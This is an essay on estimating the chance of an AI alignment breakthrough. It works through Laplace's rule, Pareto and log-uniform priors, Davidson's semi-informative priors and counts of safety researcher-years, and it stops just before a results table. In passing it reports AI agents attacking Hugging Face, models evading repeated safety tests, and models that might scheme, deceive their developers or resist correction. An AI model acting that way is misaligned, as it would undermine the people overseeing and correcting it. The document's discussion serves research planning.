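# Estimating the probability of an alignment breakthrough from priors and reference classes

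## What an alignment breakthrough would be, and why its chance is estimated from outside

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Most of the difficulty comes from these more capable systems. A developer can read and correct a weaker system's work, but she may be unable to tell a stronger system's good answers from bad ones that look good. Alignment refers to a system's aims, not its competence or morals. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* notes that an aligned system could be too stupid to do what its user wants, or could run a phishing attack for a scammer who wants one.

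Developers already have methods for this that partly work. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes two kinds of training. In one, the developer rewards a model for actions that fit a written specification, usually as judged by another AI. This works well on average but is brittle in situations that the training did not cover. In the other, the developer trains the model on text chosen to instil good dispositions, but later training towards very hard objectives can distort them. Pachocki illustrates the brittleness with the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of their training.

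Alignment has still improved measurably. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, reports results from automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour from a model and another judges the transcript. On that measure, Anthropic's Claude models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, and some fairly simple training data nearly eliminated one class of failure. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise describes more capable models as better aligned, but says the improvement is not keeping up with the rising stakes. By September 2026, Pachocki thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

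Researchers disagree about whether these methods will carry over to superhuman systems. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He argues that AI progress is smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage, so developers can fail many times and learn from it. Leike is also optimistic, but says the field is still working "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what today's models do. Hubinger (2025), also at Anthropic, says in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that current models are pretty well aligned but the hard parts have barely begun. He says the misaligned behaviour seen so far was easy to spot, often because the model wrote out its reasoning. He expects the worst trouble to come from training on long tasks that reward gathering resources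 and influence, which developers have done little of so far. Singh (2026), in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, reports that Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

The central question is whether failures will stay visible once AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. Good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence either way, because both the optimists and Hubinger expect it.

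### Steady improvement and new ideas

One way to succeed is to keep improving existing methods and fix problems as they appear. A 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog defends a version of this called "bumpers," in which developers use half a dozen or so imperfect safeguards and hope that no model can subvert all of them at once. According to the post, developers who work this way largely give up on confident, principled arguments for safety, and if they reuse the same tests many times, they start to select for models that evade them.

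The other route is a breakthrough, meaning a new idea or method that makes it much easier to align advanced AI or to show that it is aligned. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, compares the two routes. It says that practitioners may manage to adapt before failures become catastrophic, but that adopting scalable methods well in advance would reduce the risk.

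In 2023 OpenAI took the second view. Leike, then at OpenAI, and his co-lead Ilya Sutskever wrote that current techniques would not scale to superintelligence and that "new scientific and technical breakthroughs" were needed. As of 2026, however, Leike expects small improvements to existing models to yield an AI that does alignment research as well as people do, and he thinks this AI could work out how to align superintelligence if people could. New ideas would still be needed, but the AI would come up with them instead of people.

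The best reason to want a breakthrough, even if steady work is going well, is that existing methods might all fail together. Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to run ARC, puts the chance that they break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%. His *Returning to ARC* (2026) sorts most current research into efforts to shape how models generalise, to stop malicious behaviour and to detect misalignment. If very capable models end up doing whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the training, then every attempt to shape generalisation fails for the same reason. Monitoring stops working once people cannot recognise a harmful act even when somebody points to it. Detection still helps at that stage, but a developer who detects a problem may have no remedy for it. Existing work would then have given people more time, probably months or years, to find another approach.

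The chance of a breakthrough therefore differs from the chance that things go well. Steady improvement could be enough without a breakthrough, and a developer in a hurry could apply an excellent new method badly or not at all.

### What would count

Nobody can put a probability on "a breakthrough" without saying what would qualify, and the candidates differ a lot.

The most demanding kind of breakthrough is a method that scales without further invention. Christiano set this kind of target in *My research methodology*, where he wanted training algorithms that are competitive with ordinary ones and for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in the AI strategically deceiving its developers and resisting correction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith deliberately sets a lower bar in the first essay of his series on how to solve the alignment problem. He counts the problem as solved once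 people have built superintelligent agents, can safely draw on their main beneficial abilities and have not lost control. He does not require "safety at all scales", which would extend to the most powerful agents anyone could ever build, because the first safe superintelligences could help with that. A technique that works for only one generation of systems would fail Christiano's test but might pass Carlsmith's.

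If a breakthrough means a general procedure that can certify any AI, its probability is zero, however many researchers work on it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects results from computer science on the limits of verification. For simple feed-forward networks, deciding whether a system has a given non-trivial alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard, which means that no known fast procedure handles all cases. For architectures that can run any program, the problem is undecidable, which means that no procedure can solve it for every system. These are worst-case results, as Großmann says, and a developer who chooses a restricted system and a narrow property may avoid them.

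Großmann objects more broadly that human values are contested, change over time and may shift under the influence of AI itself, so there is no fixed target to align with. This is a stronger objection to aligning AI with "human values" than to making it do what its developers and users intend. He accepts that people can reach narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

A second candidate is a mechanistic theory that predicts how a network generalises to situations unlike its training. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) want to explain why a trained network behaves as it does during training, use the explanation to predict its behaviour elsewhere, and then use the predictions to change what training optimises. Christiano points out that he can run OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 on simple mathematics problems and count how many it solves, but cannot yet predict that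 number by analysing how the model works. ARC does have a result for untrained networks. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate the average output of a wide network with random weights without running it. The estimates are more accurate than those from running the network on sampled inputs.

Even "a theory" is ambiguous. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call present understanding "primitive" but argue that a real theory is emerging, and they hope it will give AI safety work rigorous foundations. The theory they foresee would mainly describe coarse statistics of training and average cases. It could be a major scientific success and still leave a developer unable to tell whether a particular model will lie when nobody is checking. Pachocki means a theory of generalisation, and he thinks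 a satisfactory one is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI.

The loosest candidate definition of a breakthrough is a large drop in the effort needed to make a convincing safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers start a safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the practice transfers poorly to AI because aviation and nuclear engineers can rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, whereas an AI model's abilities emerge unpredictably from training, and its risks change when someone fine-tunes it or connects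 it to new tools.

A new idea that made such arguments much easier to produce would count as a breakthrough even if it left training methods unchanged. Having AI agents write the same documents faster would not count, because it involves no new idea. A method that demonstrably scales would also make safety cases easier to produce, and so would a theory that predicts generalisation. A more modest advance could do so too, such as a monitoring technique that people can trust up to a known level of capability. The probability that safety cases become much easier to produce should therefore be at least as high as the probability of either the method or the theory, and two forecasters who give very different numbers may have different events in mind.

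### Recognising success

People might also fail to recognize a breakthrough, or celebrate one that isn't real. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Researchers trying to make AI more capable can train a model, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up. Alignment researchers cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the proxies reveal about the model they care about.

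That judgement can go wrong even when each piece of evidence is sound. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, imagine ten papers that each give some reason to believe a new model is not scheming. The combined case is strong if the papers are independent, but if all ten assume the same wrong picture of how models work, they all fail at once. Most sciences recover from such mistakes through later experiments. Physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to drop it. In alignment, the mistake could be exposed by the release of a dangerous system.

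Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about false success, but they also note that whole fields have refused to adopt well-supported ideas. Both errors can distort an estimate of the chance of a breakthrough, because the record of "no success so far" is a human judgement. The key idea could in principle already be in a paper that few people have read. Recognition also takes time, so a breakthrough that arrives a month before people need it may help very little. Some candidates are easier to check than others. Anyone can test whether ARC's estimates beat sampling, and Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that, if ARC's approach fails, ARC will find out within six to twelve months. It is harder to test whether success would make a superhuman system safe.

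### The outside view and the inside view

Suppose a family has lost its cat and moves house in two weeks. The family could estimate the chance of finding it in time from the details of this case: the cat is timid, it likes sheds, and the neighbour's shed was open on Tuesday. This is the inside view, which means judging an undertaking by the details of the plan. Taking the outside view would mean setting those details aside and estimating the chance from how often, and how quickly, families in the area find their lost cats.

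In this example, the *reference class* is the other lost cats in the area, a set of past cases similar enough for their success rate to be informative. The family's *prior* is the probability it would give before looking at any clues about this cat. The family could measure its search in person-days; the unit for research is the *researcher-year*, one person working full time on the problem for a year. The *arrival rate* is the chance of success per unit of time, given that success has not come yet. The *deadline* is moving day.

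If the arrival rate is a steady 5% a day, the chance of not finding the cat within 14 days is 0.95 to the 14th power, or 49%, so the chance of finding it is 51%. If more searchers doubled the rate to 10%, the chance of finding it would rise to 77%. Both figures depend on a rate that the family doesn't know, and each day without finding the cat is a reason to lower their guess.

For alignment, the deadline is usually the arrival of broadly superhuman AI, and that date can change. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace, though Christiano thinks delaying uncontrollable AI by even four years would be very challenging.

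The inside view uses more information than the outside view, and it works fairly well for steady improvement, because Leike and others can measure a trend and argue about whether it will continue. It works less well for a breakthrough, which is by definition an idea that nobody has yet made work. A person who could describe that idea well enough to judge its prospects would be most of the way to having it. ARC's agenda is a partial exception because it includes a plan to assess, but a forecast for one agenda leaves out everything that nobody has thought of. Informed people who look at the details also reach very different conclusions, as Garriga-Alonso and Hubinger did.

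The weakness of the outside view is that its forecast depends on the choice of reference class. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares person-years of effort and places AI safety above the steam engine in difficulty and probably below the Apollo programme. Hubinger uses the same landmarks and thinks Apollo-level difficulty is still very possible. The steam engine, the Apollo programme and famous mathematical conjectures, some of which stayed open for centuries, would give quite different forecasts. Past successes also can't show that alignment has a solution, so a sensible prior has to allow some chance that it has none.

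Still, the outside view lets us estimate the chance of a breakthrough without guessing what the missing idea is, and its assumptions are easy to state and change. Anyone deciding how much to spend on alignment research needs to know how likely a breakthrough is before the deadline, and how much that chance would change with more effort.

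## Rules for estimating the chance of something that has never happened

Nobody has made an alignment breakthrough yet, so the observed success rate is zero. Zero is a poor forecast, since every discovery had a success rate of zero until somebody made it. Several rules turn a run of failures into a better estimate. Each combines the length of the run with an assumption about how hard the problem looked before anyone started, and the assumption often affects the estimate more than the length of the run does.

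### Laplace's rule

In the 18th century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p. For alignment, a trial can be a calendar year, and a success is a breakthrough in that year.

Laplace assumed that before the first trial every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. If the true value is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster who has seen n failures should weight each value of p in proportion to that chance. High values lose nearly all their weight as failures accumulate. After 25 failures, a p of 20% has 0.4% as much weight as a p close to zero.

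The area under the curve (1 − p)ⁿ between 0 and 1 is 1/(n + 1). Dividing the curve by this area gives a proper probability distribution, (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. To find the chance that the next m trials fail too, the forecaster multiplies this by (1 − p)ᵐ and takes the area again, which comes to (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is whatever remains:

m / (n + m + 1)

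For a single trial this is 1/(n + 2). An easy way to remember it is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record and calculate the success rate.

If work on alignment began in 2001 and has gone 25 years without a breakthrough, the chance of one in the next year is 1/27, or just under 4%, and the chance within five years is 5/31, or about 16%.

The 16% looks sensible, but it comes from an implausible starting belief. Before any failures, Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. Somebody who used it in 2001 would have given a breakthrough a 91% chance within ten years and a 96% chance by 2026. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) raises this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their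 first year, but Laplace's rule doesn't account for this, so it lowers the probability only as failures accumulate. A forecaster who starts out far too hopeful will still be too hopeful after she updates. Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a lower first-trial probability taken from reference classes.

### How long is a trial?

Laplace's rule also requires choosing what counts as a trial, and time doesn't divide naturally into trials. With one-year trials, the rule gives AGI a 91% chance of arriving in the first ten years of work. Davidson shows that two-year trials reduce this to 83%, while one-month trials raise it to 99%.

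*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022), published by the research group Epoch, explains why this happens. In its example, two seismologists study a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. Ada counts the decade as one trial and finds a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet. Byron counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because, before seeing any data, Ada gave a quiet decade a 1/2 chance and Byron gave it 1/11.

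Sevilla and Erdil fix this by treating time as continuous instead of dividing it into intervals. They suppose that successes arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, so the chance of none in the next t years is e^(−λt). They want a prior over λ that stays the same whether time is measured in days or centuries, and the only such prior gives each rate a weight proportional to 1/λ.

Unfortunately, this prior breaks down when there have been no successes at all. It puts so much weight on rates close to zero that, after any run of failures, the chance of success is zero for ever. Sevilla and Erdil get round this by cutting Laplace's trials ever finer and seeing where the answer settles. After T years without a success, the chance of none in the next t years settles at T/(T + t), so the chance of a success is

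t / (T + t)

For alignment this is 5/30, or 16.7%, whatever the unit of time.

That is almost the same as before. Laplace's rule gives 16.6% with monthly trials and 14% even with five-year trials. The choice of trial length matters a great deal early in a project but very little once the record is much longer than one trial, so this defect now has little effect on the estimate for alignment.

The excessive optimism remains, because Sevilla and Erdil had to put the imaginary success back in to get an answer above zero. They warn that their rule is a poor guide when the record is still short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. Their difficulty also shows that a usable forecast requires some assumption about how likely success was in the first place.

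### When nobody knows the size of the problem

Some hard tasks, such as giving every child a laptop, have a predictable cost. Others could take ten or even a thousand times as much work as expected. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, Global Priorities Project, 2014) is about the second kind. Its examples include fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture and writing down a concrete description of human values.

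His model gives each problem a fixed difficulty D. People solve the problem once they have spent D units of effort on it. Nobody knows D, so the forecaster needs a prior over it.

If she has no idea of the scale, her prior shouldn't favour any scale, which leads to the Pareto distribution. After z units of effort without success, the chance that the problem is still unsolved at a larger total z′ is (z/z′)ᵃ. The chance that the next unit solves it is about a/z. With a = 1 and effort measured in years, this is exactly the time-invariant rule.

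The number a controls how quickly the chance of a very long wait falls off, and it cannot be derived from ignorance alone. Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating it from a broad class of problems that people have solved. That would probably give too high a value, because the sample would leave out problems that nobody has solved.

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, had already proposed a Pareto distribution for when researchers would see a clear path to AGI. They compared this event to a plane starting to taxi, and did not forecast the take-off itself. It makes sense to forecast the same stage for alignment, because a forecaster may be able to tell that nobody will solve alignment this year but has much less idea when somebody will see a clear path to a solution.

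Under a Pareto prior, the chance of success depends only on the ratio of future effort to past effort. Success is as likely in the next thirty years after thirty years of failure as it is in the next year after one year of failure. Davidson considers this unreasonable near the start of a project, because people had reason to expect a hard problem before they had failed at anything. He thinks it is about right much later, when the work has taken far longer than anyone first expected.

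*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) makes the related criticism that scale-free rules do not suit anything with an obvious time scale, such as a human life or a kitchen timer set for 30 minutes. A person of 80 does not have an even chance of reaching 160. Alignment has no known time scale of this kind, which is the best argument for using these rules on it.

### The log-uniform prior

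Cotton-Barratt offers an alternative that he finds easier to fill in. A forecaster might be so unsure about D that she would put no more than about 30% on any range from X to 10X. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold step has the same width, her beliefs form a broad, smooth hump. Cotton-Barratt replaces the hump with a flat box from x to y, where x is the smallest amount of effort that could plausibly have solved the problem and y is the largest it could plausibly need. Both are judgements about how the problem looked before work began. The 30% limit means that y must be at least about 2,000 times x.

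The chance of success by the time effort reaches z is the share of the box covered so far:

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Every doubling of effort is therefore worth the same, whether it takes the field from 100 researcher-years to 200 or from a million to two million.

Suppose x is 100 researcher-years, y is 10 million, and people have spent 10,000 on alignment so far. The box covers five tenfold steps and gives each a 20% chance. The field has used up two of them, so at the outset the forecaster gave it a 40% chance of succeeding by now. Since it hasn't, she rules out those two steps and gives the remaining three a third each. The next doubling of total researcher-years now gets a 10% chance, up from 6% at the outset. Of the two limits, only y still affects the estimate.

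The next researcher-year has a chance of 1/(z × (ln y − ln z)), where ln is the natural logarithm. That is about 1 in 69,000 here, compared with 1 in 10,000 under a Pareto prior with a = 1. Both formulas contain 1/z, so under either one the chance per researcher-year is roughly ten times lower once the field has done ten times as much work. The two estimates differ because the priors assign different probabilities to how hard the problem is.

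The table shows both priors applied to two amounts of further effort. Five more calendar years on top of 25 is a 20% increase.

| Prior | Chance of success if total effort grows by a fifth | Chance of success if total effort doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, a = 1 | 17% | 50% |
| Pareto, a = 1/2 | 9% | 29% |
| Log-uniform, y is 10 times the effort so far | 8% | 30% |
| Log-uniform, y is 100 times the effort so far | 4% | 15% |
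| Log-uniform, y is 1,000 times the effort so far | 3% | 10% |

The same record of failure supports estimates from 3% to 17% for the chance of success over five calendar years. Whether we count calendar years or researcher-years matters at least as much as the prior, because calendar time since 2001 will not double until 2051, but a growing field can double its total researcher-years much sooner.

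The main weakness of the log-uniform prior is its upper limit, y. If the field in the example had spent 5 million researcher-years without success, the formula would make success certain in the next doubling, because y was set at 10 million. Davidson advises using such a prior only when one is confident of success by some point, since an arbitrary end-point gives arbitrary probabilities. It's hard to name such a point for alignment.

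The flat box is also a bad approximation when the forecaster knows something definite about the difficulty. Cotton-Barratt gives the case of a task that includes 1,000 units of routine work on top of the unknown part. The task can't be finished in 500 units, and the probability may cluster just above 1,000. For alignment, the routine work could be the testing that a new method needs before anyone would trust it. In the opposite case, people know a slow method that would certainly work after 100,000 units and are looking for a shortcut. The probability then clusters near 100,000, but nobody has a method like that for superhuman AI.

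The forecaster may also see that the solution is still far off. An extra $100 spent on fusion today will not produce a reactor today, although the formula gives it a small chance. Cotton-Barratt thinks this matters less than it seems, because the near-term period when success is visibly unlikely has little effect on the value of extra funding. That may be true of fusion, but it is less comforting for alignment, where the deadline could fall within that period.

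Finally, both priors assume that the problem has a solution. Suppose the forecaster in the example had instead started with a 20% chance that alignment is impossible. Failure over the first 10,000 researcher-years was certain if alignment is impossible and had a 60% chance if it is solvable, so seeing that failure raises her probability of impossibility from 20% to 29%. The next doubling of effort then has a 7% chance of success instead of 10%.

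### What failure teaches

All these rules make a forecaster more pessimistic as time passes. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that this need not mean the problem is getting harder. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last a long time more. It appears even when the true chance of ending is constant or rising, as long as nobody knows how large that chance is.

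Suppose a problem has either a 20% or a 1% chance of being solved each year, and the two are equally likely. The estimated chance of a solution in the first year is their average, 10.5%. After 25 years without a solution, the 20% rate is very unlikely and the estimate has dropped to 1.1%, though the problem itself hasn't changed. Similarly, a sensible outsider's estimate for alignment could fall every year even as the research becomes more productive.

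A failure may also mean that the problem is hard or that people have been trying the wrong thing. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) presents an economic model in which the solver cannot tell which. She can spend resources to think up new approaches, and she divides her effort among those she has. Some approaches are flawed and never work, and the rest are valid and succeed at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy.

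An example with Wu's formula shows how little can be learned from some failures. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each approach has a 50% chance of being valid. A valid approach takes six months on average if the problem is easy and five years if it is hard. A solver who tries five approaches for a year each without success should be 91% sure that the problem is hard. If she continues with the same five, still without success, until she has spent 20 years on each, her confidence should fall to 52%, close to the initial 50%. A valid approach would probably have solved even a hard problem by then, so all five are probably flawed, and work on flawed approaches provides no evidence about difficulty. If she had instead spent the same 100 years on twenty approaches, five years each, and failed, she should be more than 99% sure that the problem is hard.

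Laplace's rule and the later ones count only total time or effort, not how varied the attempts were. Ten thousand researcher-years spent on a few closely related methods are weaker evidence that alignment is hard than the same effort spread over many different ones. Christiano worries that all attempts to shape how models generalise could fail for one shared reason, which suggests that there may be few really different approaches. If so, the lack of a breakthrough so far counts against the existing approaches but is only weak evidence about whether a new one would work.

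Failure on one approach can even slightly raise the probability that another is valid. Suppose the solver in the example spends a year on one approach and then a year on a second, both without success. The second failure raises her probability that the first approach was valid from 32% to 36%, because the difficulty of the problem now seems a better explanation for the first failure. But her expected rate of success on the first approach falls by about a tenth, so she still shouldn't expect quick results from it.

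Wu finds that the best strategy is to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones, spending longer on each as failures accumulate. A solver who knew the problem's difficulty in advance would never return to an abandoned approach. One who doesn't know it never stops inventing new approaches if hard problems are solvable, but eventually stops if "hard" means impossible. Wu assumes that the approaches are independent and equally promising at the start. This is optimistic for a field where people copy each other's ideas, but he argues that the main results still hold when both assumptions are relaxed somewhat.

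### Is research a series of trials?

Many people object to treating research as repeated trials with the same chance of success, because research builds on earlier work. No number of inventors in ancient Greece could have made an electric light bulb, since they lacked the materials and any understanding of electricity. By Edison's time there were already working bulbs, and he could look for a better filament by testing one material after another. His search was quite like a series of trials, but somebody who began counting in ancient Greece would have included many centuries of failure that had no bearing on his chances.

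Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic but argues that it does little harm. A forecaster can leave out the early years when success was out of reach, or use a model in which researchers have to complete several steps. Davidson tried some of these multi-step models. They gave much lower chances than the simple model in the early years, but came within a factor of two of it after 20 to 50 years of work. The gap narrows because a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow for the possibility that only one does.

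His main reply is that a forecaster can drop the trials altogether. The rule amounts to a probability distribution over how much effort the problem needs, and she could choose that distribution directly. He says the answer depends on how hard she thought the problem was at the start, how much she learns from failure and how fast effort will grow.

His figures for AGI mostly support this. With a 1 in 300 chance in the first year, his rule gave a 4.2% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. A flat distribution, which gave every year the same chance from the outset, raised this only to 5.3%. Changing the first-year chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 had a much larger effect, raising the result from 1.5% to 8.9%. But at 1 in 100 the shape of the distribution also mattered, and the flat one gave 16% instead of 8.9%. Davidson says that his argument is not conclusive and that he examined only a few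 models with several steps.

His reply works for a forecaster who has no idea how many steps are left, but not for one who knows that several are. In one of his examples, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. If AGI needs three independent achievements and none has happened since 1956, the chance falls to 0.8%. Similarly, the 16% chance of solving alignment within five years falls to 2.6% if success needs two independent ideas, and to 0.4% if it needs three. These figures are probably too low, since one good idea often makes the next easier to find, and Davidson calls the independence assumption aggressive. But a forecaster who thinks alignment needs both a theory of generalisation and a separate method for catching deception should estimate the chance of each, and then how much finding the first would raise the chance of finding the second.

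## Counting researcher-years: a semi-informative prior for alignment

Davidson's alternative to Laplace's rule is a *semi-informative prior*, which takes the first-trial probability from reference classes. He built it to estimate when AGI would arrive. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet. The same method works for alignment, because it doesn't require knowing what the researchers are trying.

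### The four inputs

The first input is the *first-trial probability*, written 1/N, which a forecaster can infer from a reference class. In one of Davidson's examples, which uses made-up numbers, people solve a quarter of hard computer science problems within 20 years, and a first-trial probability of 1/61 matches that rate. For AGI, he treats each calendar year as a trial and favours a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300, based mainly on how long ambitious technologies have taken to develop.

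The number of *virtual successes* controls how quickly failure changes her mind. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success to the record, but a forecaster can add more, or a fraction of one. With v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is

1 / (N + n/v)

Suppose she starts at 1/100 and then sees 100 failures. With one virtual success, her estimate falls to 1/200, and with ten it falls only to 1/110, as Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) illustrates. With a tenth of a virtual success, it falls to 1/1,100. Davidson finds this last update much too large. If the true chance were 1/100, 100 failures in a row would happen about 37% of the time, so they should lower her estimate somewhat, but not by a factor of eleven. He prefers to use between half a virtual success and one. Using one makes a first-trial probability of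 1/N easy to interpret, because it gives an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials. For example, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means she expected even odds of success within 299 years.

She also needs a *start date*, before which failures provide almost no evidence, and a definition of a *trial*. These determine how many failures she has seen and how many more trials will fit before the deadline.

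With one virtual success, the chance that the next trial fails is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). Multiplying the chances of failure for the next m trials cancels nearly everything and leaves (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m). The chance of at least one success is therefore

m / (N − 1 + n + m)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again.

A forecaster who starts with a lower first-trial probability also learns less from failure. Davidson gives the example of a traveller who lands in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If she began with a 1/2 chance of rain each day, her estimate drops to 1/12. If she began with 1/50, it drops only to 1/60, because she expected ten dry days anyway.

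### Why a trial is a percentage rise in effort

Treating each researcher-year as one trial works badly when a field grows exponentially. If cumulative effort rises 21% a year, Laplace's rule gives success a 17% chance next year, and Davidson points out that this forecast would not fall even after a million years of failure. A lower first-trial probability only postpones the problem. It also concentrates the probability around the date when total effort approaches N, so success might look much more likely after 50 years than after 30 or 70. Someone who has little idea how hard the problem is has no reason to favor one period like that.

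Davidson instead counts each 1% rise in cumulative effort as a trial. Going from 100 researcher-years to 101 then counts the same as going from 10,000 to 10,100.

He derives this from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ a constant. Then

speed of progress = δ × L × A^φ

The exponent φ is above 0 if earlier progress makes the next step easier, and below 0 if it makes the next step harder. Through the 20th century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate, which suggests that φ is below 1. Adding up progress over time then makes the level of technology, A, proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is cumulative research effort. If φ is 0.5, for example, A grows with the square of R, so every 1% rise in R raises A by 2.01%, whether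 the field is small or large.

The derivation also assumes that each 1% rise in A is equally likely to produce the discovery. This is a judgement, and it suits a forecaster whose uncertainty about the required effort covers several orders of magnitude. Davidson considered giving each equal absolute step in A the same chance, but then each further 1% rise would be more likely to bring success than the last, and he doesn't think impressive breakthroughs have become more frequent in that way.

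Nobody has measured A or φ for alignment, so applying the model to it relies on an analogy with research in general. The model also doesn't account for why a field is growing. Davidson notes that growth can be evidence of good progress, since people like to join a field that is advancing. That inference is weaker for alignment, which people may also join because increasingly powerful AI worries them.

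### From calendar years to effort

Reference classes are usually stated in years, such as how many technologies arrived within 50 years of the first serious attempt. To use them with trials based on effort, the forecaster needs to know how fast effort grows in a typical field. Davidson uses 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. If alignment research grew at that rate, trials based on effort and trials based on years should give the same answer.

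A faster-growing field gets through more trials each year. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* gives a simple conversion in which 4% growth means one trial a year, 8% means two and 2% means half a trial. The exact number of trials a year at growth rate g is ln(1 + g)/ln(1.043), which is about 4.5 at 21% growth.

Each of these trials is a 4.3% rise in cumulative effort, with the same first-trial probability as a calendar-year trial, 1/300. Trials of 1% give the same forecast if we lower the first-trial probability to about 1/1,270. For AGI, where Davidson estimated growth at 11% a year, switching from calendar-year trials to effort-based ones raised his central estimate of the probability that AGI would arrive between 2020 and 2036 from 4% to 8%.

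The 4.3% growth rate may be too low, because it is an average dominated by large fields, and small ones may typically grow faster. If the technologies in the reference class came from fast-growing fields, their record already reflects that growth, and the conversion counts it twice. Davidson therefore also tried 8.6%, near the top of the range for individual fields.

### How many people work on alignment

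*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) is the most detailed public count. McAleese listed 70 organisations that have done technical AI safety research, 67 of them still active, and estimated 604 full-time equivalents at the active ones. An exponential curve fitted to 2010–2025 gave growth of 21% a year. He also counted about 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy, who can be left out here because they are very unlikely to produce a technical breakthrough.

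For each organisation, McAleese looked at its staff page, LinkedIn and its published research, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. The largest entries are the UK's AI Security Institute (50 people), Anthropic (40), the AI model evaluator METR (31), and Google DeepMind and Apart Research (30 each). OpenAI has 15.

Several readers thought the figures for the big companies were too low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese replied that he had tried to count teams working full time on safety, and many other employees may work on it some of the time. Another reader, commenting on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought dozens of organisations were missing. Universities are probably undercounted too. In a comment on *What happened to the "only 400 people work in AI safety/governance" number*, McAleese had already said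 he suspected academic work was growing faster than the new non-profits.

One reader noticed that each revision of the data had raised the figures for earlier years, as would happen if people often worked in the field for years before McAleese found them. Extrapolating from past revisions, he suggested that the 2025 count was 50–100% too low. But part of the revision between the 2022 and 2025 versions came from a change of method. The 2022 version assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily, whereas the 2025 version assumes that it has always had its present size. The 2025 version therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, which McAleese agrees is probably too many.

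This shortcut also affects the growth rate. For 2016, the 2025 data show more than 100 technical researchers, while the 2022 data showed fewer than 50. Reaching 604 in nine years takes growth of 22% a year from 100 researchers, or 32% from 50, so the true rate could well be higher than 21%.

Extrapolating the count backwards at 21% growth a year gives about 4,200 researcher-years spent on technical safety by the end of 2026. Doubling that for the undercount gives 8,400. A breakthrough could also come from a company employee who works on safety one day a week, or from an academic who studies how neural networks generalise and doesn't call it alignment. A total of 10,000 leaves some room for these people, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

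### The reference case

Our reference case is a field that began in 2001, had accumulated 10,000 researcher-years by the end of 2026 and keeps growing at 21% a year. We want to estimate the chance of a breakthrough by the end of 2031. At that growth rate, cumulative effort will be 2.59 times as large by then, or about 25,900 researcher-years, so people will do more alignment research in those five years than in the previous 25.

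The table applies each rule to these inputs. The semi-informative rows use one virtual success. The log-uniform row requires an upper limit on how much effort the problem could take, and uses 3.5 million researcher-years. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that rocketry took roughly that much effort up to and including the Apollo programme.

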